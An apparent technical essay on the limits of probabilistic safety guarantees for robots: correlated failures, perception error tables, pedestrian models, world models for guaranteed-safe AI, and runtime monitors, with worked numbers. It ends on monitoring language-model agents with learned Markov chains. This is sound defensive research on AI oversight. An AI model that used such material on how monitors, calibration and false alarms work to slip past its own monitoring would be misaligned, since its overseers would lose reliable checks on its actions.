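Suppose each of the three doors really is open 90 percent of the time. The chance of finding all three open can still be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. It is 0.9 if the doors always open and close together, and 0.7 if no two are ever closed at once, because each door then blocks the task during a different tenth of the time. If the doors are independent, it is 0.729. With six doors, the range is 0.4 to 0.9, and independence gives 0.531.

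An invented staff meeting shows a case between the extremes. A meeting is under way 10 percent of the time, and each door is then open with probability 0.36. At other times the probability is 0.96. Each door is still open 90 percent of the time overall, but the chance that all three are open is

0.1 × 0.36³ + 0.9 × 0.96³ = 0.80

Dependence helps the robot here because it needs every door to be open, and the doors tend to close at the same times. It would be harmful if one door were a backup for another. Suppose the robot only has to get into one of the three rooms. Its chance of failure is 0.1³, or 0.001, if the doors close independently, 0.026 with the meetings, and 0.1 if the doors always close together.

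A log that records each door separately looks the same in all these cases. Records of pairs help narrow down the chance that all three doors are open. Let q be the probability that two given doors are both closed, and assume it is the same for every pair and at most 0.05. Then the chance that all three doors are open lies between 0.7 + 2q and 0.7 + 3q. If every pair is independent, q is 0.01 and the range is 0.72 to 0.73. With the meetings, q is about 0.042 and the range is 0.785 to 0.827. To estimate q, the engineer needs to know which door checks belong to the same outing, which a log reduced to one success rate per door doesn't show.

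### When the next step depends on history

In the meeting example, once the robot has found two doors closed, the probability that the third is open is 0.38, but the planner's model still uses 0.9. Leaving the meeting out of the state breaks the Markov property, which requires that the future depend on the past only through the current state.

A single door is enough to show why more data does not help. Say a robot waits at a closed door and checks it once a minute. Half of all closures are brief, and each check then finds the door open with probability 0.9. The other half are long phone calls, for which the probability is 0.1. The robot can't tell which kind it is facing, but its past checks are evidence:

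| Failed checks so far | Chance that the next check finds the door open |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.11 |
| 3 or more | about 0.10 |

A model with one "closed" state can include only one of these numbers. If the robot always waits until the door opens, the log will contain one success for every 5.6 checks, so the estimate converges to 0.18. This estimate gives the right average wait, but it implies a 1.9 percent chance that the door is still closed after 20 checks, when the true chance is 6.1 percent. Another million checks would narrow the confidence interval around 0.18 but would not reduce this error.

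The estimate also depends on the waiting rule the robot followed when it collected the data. The logged success rate is 0.50 if the robot gives up after one check and 0.33 if it gives up after three. If an engineer changes the rule but keeps the old estimate, the model becomes wrong even though nothing in the building has changed.

The remedy is to add the missing information, or a substitute for it, to the state. Here the number of failed checks, capped at three, would be enough. Each door variable then has five values instead of three (unchecked, open, and closed after one, two or at least three checks). With four doors, the model could have almost eight times as many states, and each probability would be estimated from fewer observations.

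### What the office planner takes for granted

Lacerda and colleagues avoid this loop by leaving retries to the robot's skills, so the planner receives only the final result. But they assume that once a skill reports failure, it cannot succeed for the rest of the task. For example, the model treats a closed door as closed even if somebody reopens it five minutes later.

The model also assumes that open doors stay open. The team gives an alternative for buildings where people move the doors. The model stores −1 for an unchecked door, 0 for a closed one and 1 for an open one. Every action that starts at the node in front of the door has three copies, one for each value. The copy for an open door resets the value to −1, so the robot has to check the door again the next time it wants to use it. The other two copies leave the value unchanged.

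Lacerda and colleagues give no results for this version, but a rough calculation shows how much the choice can matter. Assume that the robot has to recheck a door to get out of a room. Visiting three rooms then takes five checks, three on the way in and two on the way out, because the task ends in the last room. If each check independently finds the door open with probability 0.9, the chance of success is 0.9⁵ = 0.59, compared with 0.729 in the original. But a door that was open a minute ago is probably still open. If that probability is 0.99, the chance of success is 0.729 × 0.99² = 0.714. In this case the original assumption, though false, is closer than the cautious assumption that checks are independent. For a robot that returns to a door after two hours, independence would probably be the better approximation.

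The designer also has to match every outcome a skill can report with a successor state in the MDP. If the driving skill reports "arrived" when the robot is at a different node, the executor looks up the action for the wrong node.

The delivery task shows how far a verified event can be from the event that people care about. The robot drives to the sender, asks for the object and waits for the sender to press a button on its screen. The model then records that the robot has the object, and Lacerda and colleagues say openly that they assume the sender has put it in the basket. The formula counts the task as complete if the robot ends up at one of its final locations after any of these events:

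- The sender did not press the button before the timeout.
- The receiver pressed the button to confirm taking the object.
- The receiver did not, and the sender pressed it to confirm taking the object back.

This is a sensible definition of a robot that has done its job, but it is not the probability of a delivery. With invented numbers, let the sender respond with probability 0.9, the receiver with probability 0.8, and the sender again with probability 0.9 if the object comes back. Assume that all drives succeed. The formula then holds with probability

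0.1 + 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.982

The receiver presses the button in only 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent of runs. If one sender in twenty presses it without putting anything in the basket, and receivers still press it, the robot delivers an object in 68 percent of runs. Reading 0.982 as the delivery rate is a much larger error than most of the estimation errors discussed so far, even though 0.982 is the correct value for the formula PRISM checked. A weight sensor in the basket would detect the empty deliveries, but it would not close the gap between 98 and 72 percent, which comes from the formula.

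### A camera in the loop

Lacerda and colleagues assume that checking a door reveals its true state, but a model of a system that steers by camera has to include recognition errors. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. From each image, a neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. A controller uses these estimates to steer left, right or straight ahead. The team wanted to find the probability that the aircraft ends up more than 8 metres from the line (off the taxiway) or turns by more than 35 degrees.

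They did not try to model images. They divided position into five bands and heading into three, ran the network on 11,108 labelled images, and counted how often it put an image in the right band and in each wrong one. These frequencies replace both the camera and the network. For heading they are:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
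| Left (2,101 images) | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Right (1,972 images) | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

At each step the model draws a reading for position and one for heading, passes them to the controller, and moves the aircraft by a fixed rule. The result is a small Markov chain, which PRISM can check over 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds, however large the network is.

Păsăreanu and colleagues present their results as plots, but the published code is short enough to work through by hand. An aircraft that starts on the line, heading straight, has a 0.9 percent chance of leaving the taxiway within three steering decisions and a 1.7 percent chance of turning too far.

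Nearly all of the 0.9 percent comes from one sequence. The network reads a straight heading as left, so the controller steers right. The aircraft is now right of the line and heading right, but the network again reads the heading as further left than it is, and the controller goes straight on. After a third reading of this kind the aircraft is off the taxiway. The three steps have probabilities 0.266, 0.199 and 0.172, and the model multiplies them:

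0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 = 0.009

The multiplication assumes that the network's errors are independent from frame to frame. Low sun or a wet surface could cause the same misreading in every frame until the aircraft has moved on. In the extreme case, where the third error occurs only together with the other two, the whole sequence has probability 0.172. The aircraft would then leave the taxiway in 17 percent of such starts instead of 1 percent, even though the error table would be identical. Nobody has shown that TaxiNet's errors persist like this, but the table cannot rule it out because each image is counted separately.

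Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis requires the images to be independent samples from a fixed distribution, and they leave relaxing this assumption to future research. Independence also matters for a check they add to reject doubtful images. The check rejects 18 percent of images, and ten rejections in a row would make the system abort. If frames are independent, the probability of ten in a row is about 3 in 100 million, but a dirty lens could cause all ten.

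They also treat errors in position and heading as independent, and say that a joint table would be more precise. That table would need a row for each of the 15 combinations of bands. The bands also put an aircraft 1.5 metres from the line in the same state as one exactly on it, although the first needs a much smaller push to reach the next band. The team plans to use finer bands and to validate the model in hardware simulations.

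One fault in the paper is a labelling error. When the aircraft was on the centre line, the network placed it too far left in 40 images and too far right in 604. The code printed for the confidence-interval analysis swaps these two counts, which raises the calculated chance of leaving the taxiway within three decisions from 0.9 to 1.4 percent. This may be only a misprint, since the paper's other listings have the right order. But if the program also had the swap, the intervals for that model describe an aircraft whose position estimates err in the opposite direction, and more images would have narrowed the intervals without correcting the error.

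Intervals help with the sampling error in such tables. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) builds interval MDPs of sensing and perception that are conservative with high probability, and proves that combining them with conservative models of the controller and the physical system gives a conservative model of the whole. Persistent errors remain difficult because, after two misreadings with a common cause, the chance of a third may be close to 1, and no interval fitted to single frames would include that probability.

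### Faults in the controller's surroundings

Verifying a neural network is often easier than verifying its environment. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) analyses networks that control a system directly. Its method, MOSAIC, groups the infinitely many possible states into boxes, works out which actions the network can choose in each box, and builds an MDP whose worst-case failure probability is an upper bound on the real one. The bound holds for every starting state in a box, which testing cannot establish.

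The analysis needs two further inputs. One is a deterministic model of the physical environment, which Bacci and Parker assume is known. The other is a fault model, which gives the probability of faults such as an action failing to execute or a "sticky" action executing twice. These probabilities depend only on the chosen action, so the model treats faults at different steps as independent. If an action fails with probability 0.01, the model gives two failures in a row a probability of 0.0001. But if the cause is a burned-out motor, the action will fail at every later step, and the probability of two failures in a row is nearly 0.01. The modeller could account for this by adding a "motor broken" variable to the state, but only if they anticipate this kind of fault.

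Bacci and Parker tested the method on two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging a pendulum. The equations of motion for both are known by definition. A real cart has friction and a worn wheel, and the theorem covers them only if the environment model includes them.

### Predicting people

People are the hardest part of a robot's surroundings to model, because they have goals and memories and react to the robot. *Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2018) uses a model of pedestrians that other researchers had learned from experiments in a virtual environment. The simulated person walks along a path, avoids obstacles and picks up litter. For each of these goals, a learned table scores a step to the left, straight ahead or to the right, and a formula turns the weighted scores into probabilities. A temperature parameter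 controls how random the person's steps are.

The tables do not always determine what happens next, such as which obstacle the person responds to when two are equally close. Junges and colleagues leave such choices open and compute the lowest and highest probability over all ways of making them. When they add a robot, an opponent makes these choices, which turns the model into a stochastic game. The robot's strategy then works whatever the opponent chooses. The game takes a lot of computation to build, up to 200 hours for one 11 × 11 grid.

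The trade-off analysis therefore uses a simpler model in which fixed rules break the ties. On an 8 × 8 grid, one strategy gets the robot across without a crash with probability 0.92 within 10 steps and 0.93 within 30 steps. For another strategy, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.99. An operator could use these figures to decide how much speed to give up for safety, provided the simulated pedestrian resembles a real one.

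Junges and colleagues found several signs that the model does not match how people walk. On a 20 × 20 grid, most simulated walks took more than 30 steps, because the model rewards people for visiting waypoints but does not penalise them for walking in circles. The simulated people wander in wavy lines and often leave the grid, whose edges are not represented in the tables. They have no memory, and some table entries are unexplained outliers. The team considers it quite likely that the model contradicts what the original experimenters observed. These findings are a good argument for using model checking to find faults in a learned model, and a reason not to rely on the 0.99 figure.

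How the person responds to the robot is also an assumption. In one version the person ignores the robot, and in the other the person treats it as a stationary obstacle. The first seems more cautious because nobody steps aside for the robot, but the worst case would be a child who runs towards it.

A safety study of a farm robot includes such a person. Adam, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment*, model a robot that treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light, which can injure people's eyes. The area around it has a green zone beyond 7 metres, a yellow zone from 3 to 7 metres and a red zone within 3 metres. The robot pauses if its detector notices somebody in the green or yellow zone. The probabilities of moving one zone closer depend on the kind of person:

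| Person | Into green | Into yellow | Into red | All three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Less aware | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.245 |
| Aware | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.075 |

The last column is the product. The study gives no data to support these probabilities or the detector's accuracy. That accuracy is 0.99 in both zones for a high-performance detector, and 0.4 in the green zone and 0.7 in the yellow zone for a normal one. Adam and colleagues conclude that, while the robot changes rows, a normal detector reduces the risk of injury by a factor of 10 and a high-performance one by a factor of 100.

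These ratios are more useful than the injury probabilities because they compare both designs using the same model of a person. They still depend on how detection errors are related. A detector that misses 1 percent of people in each zone misses 1 in 10,000 in both if the errors are independent. If it misses the same people in both zones, perhaps because they are crouching behind leaves, it misses 1 in 100. Adam and colleagues also assume the effect of warning lights and sounds, which they build into the approach probabilities. The model can be used to estimate how much greater awareness would reduce the risk of injury, but not whether a louder alarm would make people more aware.

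The study handles one label well by counting an injury as soon as somebody enters the red zone. Many of those people would be unharmed, so errors in this label overstate the danger, unlike the delivery robot's button, which overstates success. Adam and colleagues intend the framework mainly for early design work, and it suits that purpose better than it suits certifying a finished robot.

### Can a world model support a safety guarantee?

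These difficulties are also relevant to a much more ambitious proposal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems in general. Its approach combines a world model that describes how the system affects its environment, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that establishes whether the system meets the specification with respect to the world model. The office planner has the same structure on a small scale, with the MDP as the world model, the LTL formula as the specification and PRISM as the verifier.

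The main objection, which predates the proposal, is that every proof could be correct and still establish little about the world. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points out that formal verification requires a formal model of the environment as well as of the system and the property. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) explains why this is a bigger problem for AI than for ordinary software. An entire operating-system kernel, seL4, has been mathematically proved to meet its formal specification, but the correctness of such software is defined relative to a fixed and known model of the machine. Robots and other AI systems work in environments that their designers only partly know.

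Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They ask only for a model that covers all future effects relevant to the specification, not a complete model of the world, and they want it to err on the side of caution where feasible. Whether that answers the objection depends on how much caution weakens the guarantee. For the three doors, dropping the independence assumption altogether lowers the guarantee only from 0.729 to 0.7. For the taxiing aircraft, allowing errors to persist raises the risk from about 1 percent to 17 percent or more, which would make the guarantee useless. For the farm robot, a cautious model would have to assume that a person always walks into the red zone.

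Caution also helps only with effects that someone has identified as relevant. A modeller who knows that doors may be correlated can allow for the worst correlation, but cannot allow for people pressing the button with an empty basket without having considered that possibility. This seems to be the stronger half of the sceptical case, since no calculation within the model can show that the list of relevant effects is complete.

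More recent work disagrees about where the world model should come from. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn it themselves, in a form that a verifier can analyse, and keep correcting it as they act. It cites research in which the learned abstraction's error can be measured. This would improve on models that a designer now writes once and never revises. But an error measured on data reflects the conditions in which the agent gathered the data, so the approach makes the same assumption that Păsăreanu and colleagues made about their images.

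*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), which discusses AI agents that act in the physical world, is more reserved about formal guarantees. It describes them as precise but valid only relative to a specification and a system model, and notes that writing a correct specification is error-prone. Language models could do some of this writing. RoboGuard, one system the paper describes, uses a trusted language model to turn safety rules into temporal logic, then corrects a robot's plan to comply with them. However, the paper also cites a 2025 case study by Ramani and colleagues in which GPT-5 usually produced formal models with correct syntax, but whether those models had the right meaning remained unresolved. A verifier will accept a well-formed formula even if it wrongly counts an absent sender as a completed delivery.

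The proposal looks most convincing where engineers can change the environment to fit the model. Adam and colleagues' robot has no physical barrier, so its guarantee depends on the probability that a stranger will walk towards it at night. A fence that kept everyone more than 3 metres away would replace that guess with an assumption that an inspector could check. There is no obvious equivalent to the fence for an AI system that advises people or negotiates with them, because its effects depend on human behaviour, which these models describe least accurately.

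## Detecting mismatch while the system is running

Even a model with the right structure and accurate probabilities goes out of date. The office planner of Lacerda and colleagues uses different figures for different times of day, but it bases each policy on the figures for a single time. In the earlier example, the drive from v3 to v4 fails with probability 0.1 at nine in the morning and 0.4 at lunchtime. Suppose a robot receives a policy based on the morning figures, waits for a slow sender, and then has to make this drive three times during lunch. Under the morning model, the probability that all three drives succeed is 0.9³ = 0.729, but the real probability is 0.6³ = 0.216.

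Lacerda and colleagues argue that the snapshot is a good trade-off between accuracy and planning speed. Going from map to policy took under seven seconds even in their largest building, so a robot can replan when the hour changes. Replanning this way handles only changes that the time-of-day model predicts. If the staff kitchen moves to another corridor, the robot has to detect the change from its own log.

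### Pooling old and new data

Suppose a robot attempts the same drive 1,000 times and succeeds 900 times. Then something changes, and only 60 of the next 100 attempts succeed. The pooled estimate is 960/1,100, or 0.87, although the current success rate is about 0.6. The usual 95 percent interval around the pooled estimate runs from 0.85 to 0.89, which excludes both the old rate of 0.9 and the new one. If the robot keeps pooling all its attempts, it needs about 2,000 drives after the change before the estimate falls to 0.7.

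Using only the last 100 drives gives an estimate of 0.6 and an interval of 0.50 to 0.70. Zhao and colleagues mention earlier methods that instead give observations less weight as they age. If every new drive reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 2 percent, the estimate falls to about 0.64 within 100 drives of the change. But the estimate never becomes precise, even in a building where nothing changes, because it is based on the equivalent of about 100 observations.

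### From the log to a new plan

Runtime verification repeats the original analysis while the system operates. A full cycle has five steps:

1. Log the outcome and duration of each action, along with the state in which it started.
2. Update the model's probabilities and durations.
3. Test whether recent data still fit the model.
4. Recompute the guaranteed quantity with the updated model.
5. If the result no longer meets the requirement, make a new plan or switch to a fallback.

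Epifani, Ghezzi and colleagues (2009) presented an early version in *Model Evolution by Run-Time Parameter Adaptation*. Their framework keeps a Markov chain model of a running program, updates it from observed behaviour, and analyses it again to detect or predict requirement violations, which can trigger automatic reconfiguration. They demonstrated it with numerical simulations of an application that combines several web services. Their estimator starts from a prior and weights all later observations equally, so after a long stable period it reacts to a change as slowly as the pooled estimate does.

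Zhao and colleagues designed a similar cycle for underwater vehicles, which have little power for computation at sea. Before the mission, PRISM derives a symbolic formula for each guaranteed quantity, as it does for the tool FACT. During the mission, the vehicle only substitutes the latest estimates into these formulas. The verifier is separate from the planner, so a fault in the planner does not necessarily disable it.

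Zhao and colleagues also use the width of an estimate as a warning. Suppose their range of priors for a drive's success rate is 0.85 to 0.95, with a weight of 100 to 300 imaginary observations, and the robot then makes 100 drives:

| Successes in 100 drives | Updated interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.863–0.938 | 0.075 |
| 60 | 0.725–0.863 | 0.138 |

The interval starts with a width of 0.10. It narrows when the data agree with the prior and widens when they conflict, because the method then gives the prior's lower end a weight of 100 and its upper end a weight of 300. The widening is a useful sign of a mismatch, but the wider interval is a poor basis for a new guarantee because it still excludes the observed rate of 0.6.

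In the simulated fiftieth mission, the bounds on the vehicle's chances of success and of catastrophic failure widened during the first 100 of 522 steps, although the true probabilities had not changed. One reason was that the vehicle had not yet found the valve panel. Finding it at step 101 narrowed the bounds. An operator who treated any widening as a sign that the true probabilities had changed would have aborted a normal mission.

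Zhao and colleagues then describe two cases they leave for future experiments. In the first, the vehicle enters a large body of muddy water, and the probability of returning from poor to normal visibility changes from 0.3 to 0.8. (As described, this change would get the vehicle out of the mud sooner, so the number may be a mistake.) The estimate for that one transition should conflict with its prior throughout the mission. In the second, a faulty sensor fails to detect the mud. The vehicle still classifies its state as searching in clear water, but it neither finds the panel nor registers poor visibility. Several estimates should then conflict with their priors at the same time, which points to an error in recognising the state.

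### Learning intervals that can widen again

*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) combines the same kind of interval with robust planning. The method starts with an interval from ε to 1 − ε for the probability of every uncertain transition, where ε is a small positive number. It computes the policy with the best worst-case performance for these intervals, collects more data, updates the intervals and repeats. An engineer can stop it at any time and take the latest policy, together with its worst-case performance in the learned model.

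The alternative is intervals with a PAC guarantee, but Suilen and colleagues point out that the inequality behind them assumes independent samples from a fixed distribution. If the distribution changes, an interval based on all the data can shrink around a value that was never true. Their own intervals can move and widen, so they suit changing environments better, but they don't have the same statistical guarantee.

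(The formula they print for PAC intervals also seems to contain an error. To cover all transitions simultaneously, it divides the width of each interval by the number of transitions, when it should divide the permitted error rate. With 1,000 transitions, 1,000 observations for each and 95 percent confidence, the margin should grow from 0.043 to 0.073, but the printed formula gives 0.00004.)

They compared their approach with robust policies based on intervals from UCRL2, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on several benchmarks, and they report that it is effective and can adapt when the environment changes. It has two limitations on a real robot. The modeller has to know which transitions are possible, so the method cannot add an outcome that a building renovation has just made possible. The method also explores optimistically, collecting data where the outcome might turn out well. This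 is harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot the worst-case guarantee would cover the policy that the method returns and not the exploratory drives needed to find it.

### How long it takes to notice a change

Change-point detection aims to detect a change soon after it happens without raising too many false alarms. A common method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. For the drive from v3 to v4, a simple version adds 3 points to a score after each failure and subtracts 1 after each success, with a minimum score of zero. The score tends to fall by 0.6 points per drive when the failure rate is 0.1 and rise by 0.6 when it is 0.4. The robot raises an alarm when the score reaches a set threshold.

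Treating the score as a small Markov chain gives the average waiting times, starting from a score of zero:

| Alarm threshold | Drives until a false alarm, failure rate 0.1 | Drives until detection, failure rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | about 500 | 12.5 |
| 12 | about 2,500 | 17.5 |
| 15 | about 11,700 | 22.5 |

Raising the threshold by 3 points makes false alarms almost five times less frequent and delays detection by only five drives. The delay is measured in drives on this edge, so if the robot uses the edge five times a day, a delay of 17.5 drives lasts three and a half days. This kind of detector can catch a lasting change, such as a moved kitchen, but it is too slow to catch today's lunch crowd, so the planner still needs a time-of-day model.

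Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the failure rate rises only from 0.1 to 0.15, the detector with a threshold of 12 needs about 400 drives on average. For a task that uses the edge three times, that change lowers the probability of avoiding failure from 0.729 to 0.614. Other scores would detect small changes faster, but they would detect large ones more slowly or raise more false alarms.

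When an alarm goes off, the planner also has little data on the new failure rate. Typically there have been about 7 failures in 17 drives since the change, which gives a 95 percent interval of 0.18 to 0.67. Even this interval is somewhat unreliable, because the alarm is more likely to come just after an unlucky series of failures. The exact time of the change is also unknown, so it is unclear which observations to discard.

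### The guarantee before the alarm

The old guarantee stops applying when the environment changes, but the display may keep showing 0.729 until the alarm. With a threshold of 12 and a new failure rate of 0.4, the alarm takes an average of 17.5 drives, during which the robot fails on average 0.4 × 17.5 = 7 times. The old model predicts fewer than two failures over the same drives. Seven rescues are a nuisance in an office, but if each failure meant losing an underwater vehicle, a detector that counts failures would be useless.

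An operator who knows how often changes happen can include the detection delay in a long-run guarantee. If a change occurs once every 1,000 drives and goes unnoticed for 17.5 of them, unnoticed changes affect about 1.75 percent of drives. For tasks that start at random times and finish quickly, the average success probability is then at least 0.9825 × 0.729, or about 0.716. During the affected days, however, a task with three affected drives has a success probability of only 0.216. The average also depends on the frequency of changes, which the operator must estimate from events even rarer than failures.

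### Monitoring assumptions directly

An assumption monitor checks at run time whether a condition used in the verification still holds, and can sometimes react before the task fails. In the earlier example with staff meetings, the probability that no meeting is under way is 0.9 before the robot checks any doors. It falls to 0.36 after one closed door and to about 0.03 after two, so the robot can abandon the ordinary-day model within a single outing. This works only because someone has already thought of meetings and estimated how they affect doors.

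Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, extend this to systems with several assumptions. Their framework has three steps:

1. Verify the system under explicit assumptions and write the condition for safety as a logical formula, such as "A₁ and A₂".
2. Build a monitor for each assumption that outputs the probability that the assumption holds, and calibrate it on data.
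3. Combine the outputs into one confidence that the guarantee applies.

A monitor is calibrated if its outputs match how often the assumption holds. For example, the assumption should hold 90 percent of the times the monitor outputs 0.9. Ruchkin and colleagues measure deviations from this in three ways. Suppose a monitor outputs 0.9 half the time and 0.5 the other half, and the assumption holds 85 percent of the time in the first case and 70 percent in the second. The expected calibration error is the average gap, (0.05 + 0.20)/2 = 0.125. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap, 0.20. The conservative calibration error, which they introduce, counts only overconfidence, so here it is 0.05.

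One can combine two monitors by multiplying or averaging their outputs. Suppose the outputs are 0.9 and 0.8, and both are accurate. The product, 0.72, is the correct probability that both assumptions hold if they are independent given the observations. If they may be dependent, that probability lies between 0.7 and 0.8. The simple average, 0.85, is too high in every case. Ruchkin and colleagues prove bounds on the calibration error for both the product and a weighted average, but they bound overconfidence only for the product. The product is therefore the more natural choice when the guarantee depends on every assumption holding.

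The combined confidence predicts safety only if the assumptions are relevant to safety. If engineers verify a system only for perfect sensors, the monitor will almost always report a violation, because real sensors are noisy, and most of those alarms will be unrelated to danger. A broader model avoids this but is harder to verify. Ruchkin and colleagues started with small models that they could verify and extended them gradually.

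The framework was tested on a simulated car that has to climb a hill and on an underwater vehicle, both controlled by neural networks. The combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones and helped predict safety violations.

Good calibration alone does not make a monitor useful. If an assumption holds on 99 percent of missions, a monitor that always outputs 0.99 is perfectly calibrated but never identifies a bad mission. An operator therefore also needs to know how often the monitor misses a violation and how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose it detects 95 percent of violations and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of other missions. For 10,000 missions, 100 of them with a violation, the results are:

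| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption violated | 95 | 5 |
| Assumption holds | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16 percent, are real. But a mission without an alarm has only about a 0.05 percent chance of a violation. If a system has three such monitors with independent false alarms, and any one of them can stop the mission, false alarms interrupt about 14 percent of normal missions.

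### Stopping, switching policy or asking for help

Ruchkin and colleagues name several responses to an alarm, including a backup controller, a recovery manoeuvre and human assistance. Zhao and colleagues suggest aborting the mission or restarting it with a repaired policy. The best response depends on the system and on how much information the alarm provides.

Stopping is the simplest choice, but it is safe only if the system can safely stay where it is. An office robot can usually wait in a corridor, though not in front of the fire exit at v0. An underwater vehicle in a strong current may not be able to hold its position. Ruchkin and colleagues treat false alarms as safe and missed alarms as unsafe, which is reasonable only if the response to a false alarm is harmless.

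A robust policy lets the system continue with a lower guarantee. Suppose the normal policy succeeds with probability 0.9 if its assumptions hold and 0.2 if they don't, and the robust policy succeeds with probability 0.7 in both cases. The robot should switch to the robust policy when its confidence in the assumptions falls below 5/7, or about 71 percent. The 0.7 is guaranteed only if the changed environment is in the set of models used to compute the robust policy. That set may include a crowd in the kitchen, but probably not a newly built wall.

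Asking a person is the best response to events that no one has modelled, as long as somebody is available and understands the problem. A robot in an empty office at night may wait hours for an answer. An operator may also start to dismiss alarms after finding that five out of six are false.

If the planner can prepare alternatives in advance, the system can also try changes that need little computation before those that need more. In *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning*, Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2025) use three levels of replanning for a team of people and robots in a Portuguese vineyard. The planner first produces several verified plans with different trade-offs between success probability and cost. If a task fails or a requirement changes, it looks for a suitable alternative among these plans. If there is none but the basic assignment of tasks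 still works, it recalculates details such as the number of retries. Otherwise, it plans again from the beginning. The mission must succeed with probability at least 0.95 at every level, and Vázquez and colleagues report that this approach reduces computation. However, the new plan is only as reliable as the success rates in the updated model, and switching plans quickly does not help if the robot has misdiagnosed the cause of the failure.

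The fallback changes the guarantee even when there is no mismatch. If false alarms stop 5 percent of outings that would otherwise follow the three-door policy, the success probability falls from 0.729 to 0.693. The system would then miss a requirement of 0.7 that it would have met without the monitor. The model used for verification should therefore include the monitor, its false alarms and the fallback.

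### Comparing predictions with outcomes

The most direct test of a guarantee is to run the system and count successes. Suppose the model predicts a success probability of 0.729 for the three-door task, and the operator wants to know whether the true probability is only 0.512, as it would be if each door were open 80 percent of the time. With 30 independent runs, the operator can reject the prediction if 17 or fewer succeed. This rule wrongly rejects a correct prediction 4 percent of the time and detects the lower probability 78 percent of the time.

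Passing the test only weakly supports the guarantee. If 22 of the 30 runs succeed, the observed rate is 0.733, but the lower 95 percent confidence limit is about 0.57. If the true success probability is 0.729, an operator would need about 1,500 runs to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating that it is at least 0.7.

Guarantees close to 1 are even harder to check. Supporting a success probability of at least 0.999 with 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. One failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 runs. At 17 seconds each, 3,000 runs take more than 14 hours of driving. If each run lasted a day, the test would take over eight years with one vehicle.

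Testing the parts of the model can be faster. About 70 independent door checks are enough to distinguish a rate of 0.9 from 0.8 with the same error limits. Each three-door outing provides three checks, so this takes 23 or 24 outings. The results also show which door is responsible for a mismatch. But tests of individual doors can't show whether the doors tend to close at the same time, so the operator still needs records of complete runs.

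A working robot rarely repeats a task under identical conditions, but the operator can check predictions across different tasks by recording the predicted probability of success before each one and comparing the sum of the predictions with the number of successes. For 100 tasks with a prediction of 0.9 and 100 with a prediction of 0.6, the expected number of successes is 150, with a standard deviation of about 5.7 if the tasks are independent. A total of 135 would be strong evidence against the predictions. A total of 150 could still hide errors that checking each group separately would reveal, for instance if 80 tasks in the first group and 70 in the second succeeded.

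These tests need independent runs. The runs should also be new, because a model tends to fit the data used to build it. As with simulation, checking the result after every run makes the tests unreliable unless the operator uses a sequential test designed for repeated checks.

### What the office robots measured

Lacerda and colleagues report that robots in the later years of the STRANDS project used the office planner's model for more than eight months in total, with single deployments lasting up to four months. The sites included a care home in Vienna and offices in Tewkesbury and Milton Keynes. The delivery task, with its 94 map nodes, took place in Milton Keynes. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the robots' software reran model checking as the map of the environment changed, so replanning was part of normal operation.

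This record is good evidence that the planner is fast enough for daily use and that robots can execute its policies for months. But Lacerda and colleagues do not compare predicted with observed success rates for any of the deployments. A robot that performs ten tasks a day for eight months produces about 2,400 outcomes. If the software had stored each prediction with its outcome, the data would have been enough to detect an average error of two or three percentage points.

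In their survey, Kwiatkowska and colleagues report only that the generated policies beat hand-designed ones in the sea trial mentioned earlier (Budd and co-workers, 2022). Testing the guarantee would also require comparing the model's predictions with what the vehicles achieved.

Paterson and Calinescu made this kind of comparison for their web services, which is how they found the errors in the exponential model.

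### Monitoring language-model agents

Researchers have recently applied runtime checking to agents that use a large language model to choose actions such as searching files or sending messages. Designers don't specify the transition probabilities of such an agent, so researchers have to build the probabilistic model from traces, which are logs of the agent's past runs.

*ProbGuard* (2025) learns a Markov chain from an agent's traces to predict safety violations. Each state in the chain records only the facts that a given safety property mentions, such as whether the user has logged in and whether the agent has exposed personal data. The algorithm converts each trace into a sequence of these states, counts the transitions, and collects traces until a PAC bound on the error holds. At run time, a monitor can look up the current state and warn if the probability of later reaching an unsafe state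 is too high. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, classifies this approach as probabilistic model checking.

The algorithm also uses Laplace smoothing, which adds a small count to every transition so that unobserved ones do not get probability zero. The size of this count can affect the estimated risk. Suppose an agent has visited a state 300 times, and one of the four possible next states is unsafe but has never been observed to follow it. Adding 1 to each count gives the unsafe transition a probability of 1/304, which means a 28 percent chance of at least one occurrence in 100 visits. Adding 0.1 instead gives about 3 percent. In the published pseudocode, the chain contains only states that have appeared in some trace, so smoothing cannot add an unsafe state that the agent has never reached.

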